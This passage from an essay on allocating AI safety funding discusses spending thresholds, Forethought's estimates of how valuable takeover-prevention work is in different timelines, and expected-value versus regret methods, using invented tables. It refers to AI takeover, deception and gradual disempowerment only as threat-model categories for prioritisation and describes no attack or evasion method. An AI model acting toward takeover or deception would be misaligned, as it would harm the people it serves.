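The result depends on logarithmic returns, which depend on the funder not knowing where the threshold is. Suppose the funder learns that work on scenario C achieves nothing until total spending reaches 30, perhaps because C requires a monitoring system that is useless until every data centre has it. The 20 new units would bring C only to 25, so the funder should give C nothing and spend all 20 on B. If the threshold were 25, spending all 20 on C might be best, and holding back even one unit would waste the other 19. Before applying the formula, a funder should ask whether half-finished work would be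 worth anything. If not, several funders may have to commit money together.

### Forethought's estimates of leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on what happens afterwards. A world that avoids takeover could still end up under a dictator. The paper is responding to the common view that work aimed at an early arrival of powerful AI has the most leverage, because few others will have time to help and the danger of takeover is greater.

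Forethought distinguishes between reducing the risk of AI takeover and improving the future that follows if there is no takeover, for example by preventing coups. Reducing the risk is worth more if that future would be good, and improving the future is worth more if people are likely to avoid a takeover. Suppose the future is worth 100 without a takeover and nothing with one, and the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60%. Reducing the risk by one percentage point adds 1 unit of expected value, while raising the value of a future without a takeover from 100 to 102 adds 1.2.

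Forethought then compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. Two of its researchers separately estimated how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover:

| AI research fully automated by the end of | First researcher's estimate | Second researcher's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both rated 2035 highest. They thought an earlier date would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and a later one would give China's government more influence over the future. Reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

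Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably can't, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a short time, but in a later scenario they might pay for large numbers of AI researchers. The same beliefs about AI can therefore imply different priorities for a researcher and a donor. Forethought also tentatively recommends that people trying to improve how the future goes if there is no takeover should aim at scenarios more than ten years away, when survival is more likely.

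The numbers are not very reliable, as Forethought acknowledges. For the 2027 scenario, its two researchers put the chance that people with good enough values would hold power, provided the world avoided several other disasters, at 57% and 16%. They wrote that if they had made their estimates on a different day, a different date could easily have come out best. The argument that leverage includes the value of what survives is much stronger than the ranking of the dates. The practical advice has also changed, because by December 2026 only a year remained in the earliest scenario. A project that needs two years can no longer help in that scenario, however much leverage it would have had.

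One forum participant defended the focus on early scenarios by arguing that only work for later ones can wait. This is true of many experiments but not of training students or founding a research field, which may take a decade to produce results. A five-year project with a 20% chance of finishing too late still has 80% of its expected value. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work for early scenarios is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

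### Expected value or the smallest regret?

All these calculations need probabilities, and experts may disagree too much to supply them. Climate economists have a similar problem when they don't know which model of the economy and climate is right. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes two methods that don't require probabilities. The max-min method is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The min-max regret method is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result possible in the same scenario.

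In this invented example, a funder can choose one of four plans, and the first two columns of numbers give the percentage points of risk that each plan removes:

| Plan | Sudden takeover | Visible failures | Expected value if sudden takeover is 10% likely | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for sudden takeover | 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Work only on visible failures | 0 | 12 | **10.8** | 20 |
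| Divide the money between them | 12 | 8 | 8.4 | **8** |
| Fund a measure that works equally well in both | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 11 |

Working only on visible failures has the highest expected value, but the funder gives up 20 points if a sudden takeover comes. Dividing the money limits the loss to 8 points in either case. The max-min method chooses the measure that works equally well in both cases, because it guarantees 9 points. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* warns that this method is often too conservative.

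Expected value and regret favor more similar choices if the funder is unsure about the 10% probability of a sudden takeover. Working only on visible failures has the highest expected value if that probability is below 25%, and preparing only for sudden takeover has the highest if it is above 50%. Between those figures, dividing the money is best by both standards. A funder whose advisers' estimates range from 10% to 60% could reasonably divide the money without settling their disagreement.

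Minimising regret has serious weaknesses. It gives a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance as much influence as a likely one, so whoever writes the list of scenarios has great power over the result. An option that nobody chooses can also change the result. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would remove 25 points of risk in a sudden takeover but add 10 points otherwise. Its largest regret is 22, so the funder rejects it. But it raises the best possible result in a sudden takeover from 20 to 25, which increases the largest regret from dividing the money to 13. Preparing only for sudden takeover now has the smallest maximum regret, at 12, although neither plan has changed.

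*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses expected value for the uncertain quantities within each of 100 models from the climate literature, then compares policies across the models by their largest regret. A funder of AI safety could similarly use probabilities within each threat model, such as for how many months a takeoff lasts, and compare regret between threat models. This is most useful when advisers roughly agree about the details of each scenario but not about which scenario is real.

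### Limits of the calculations

Adding up probability times leverage works only if the scenarios don't overlap, but the main threat models do. Suppose a funder assigns 30% probability to harm from many competing systems and 30% to gradual disempowerment, and half of each figure comes from stories like the Production Web, which belong to both. Together the two threat models cover 45% of the probability, not 60%, and a grant that addresses the Production Web will look twice as valuable as it is. The funder can avoid this by treating the overlap as a separate scenario. The probabilities must also add up to 100%, so the list needs an entry for catastrophes nobody has described yet, and any project's leverage over those is hard to estimate.

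There is little evidence for the probabilities. After weeks of argument, the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment still differed more than a hundredfold in their estimates of existential catastrophe from AI. If both groups divided that risk among threat models in the same proportions, they would disagree about how much to spend on AI safety overall but rank safety projects in the same order, because the hundredfold difference would cancel out. The relative probabilities therefore matter most for choosing between safety projects, and funders can test how much these would have to change to alter a decision. In the budget example, scenario C's weight could fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and its first new unit would still be worth as much as B's.

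Leverage also varies from person to person. Suppose an average researcher has a leverage of 3 on deception and 2 on gradual disempowerment, after allowing for the probability of each. A political scientist who is half as good as average at work on deception and twice as good at work on disempowerment has a leverage of 1.5 on deception and 4 on disempowerment. The political scientist should therefore work on disempowerment, even though the average researcher should work on deception. The field should aim for a balanced portfolio, but few people should divide their own week among four threat models.

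People who make these choices separately can also overshoot. If 200 researchers each notice that the same topic is neglected and all move to it, it will no longer be neglected. They need to know what other people are planning as well as what the field spent last year. Cotton-Barratt found no difference of several orders of magnitude between his two scenarios, so he expected that an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other. Someone with an exceptional project, or a rare chance to influence a particular company or government, may therefore do better to pursue it than to switch to the threat model with the highest average leverage.
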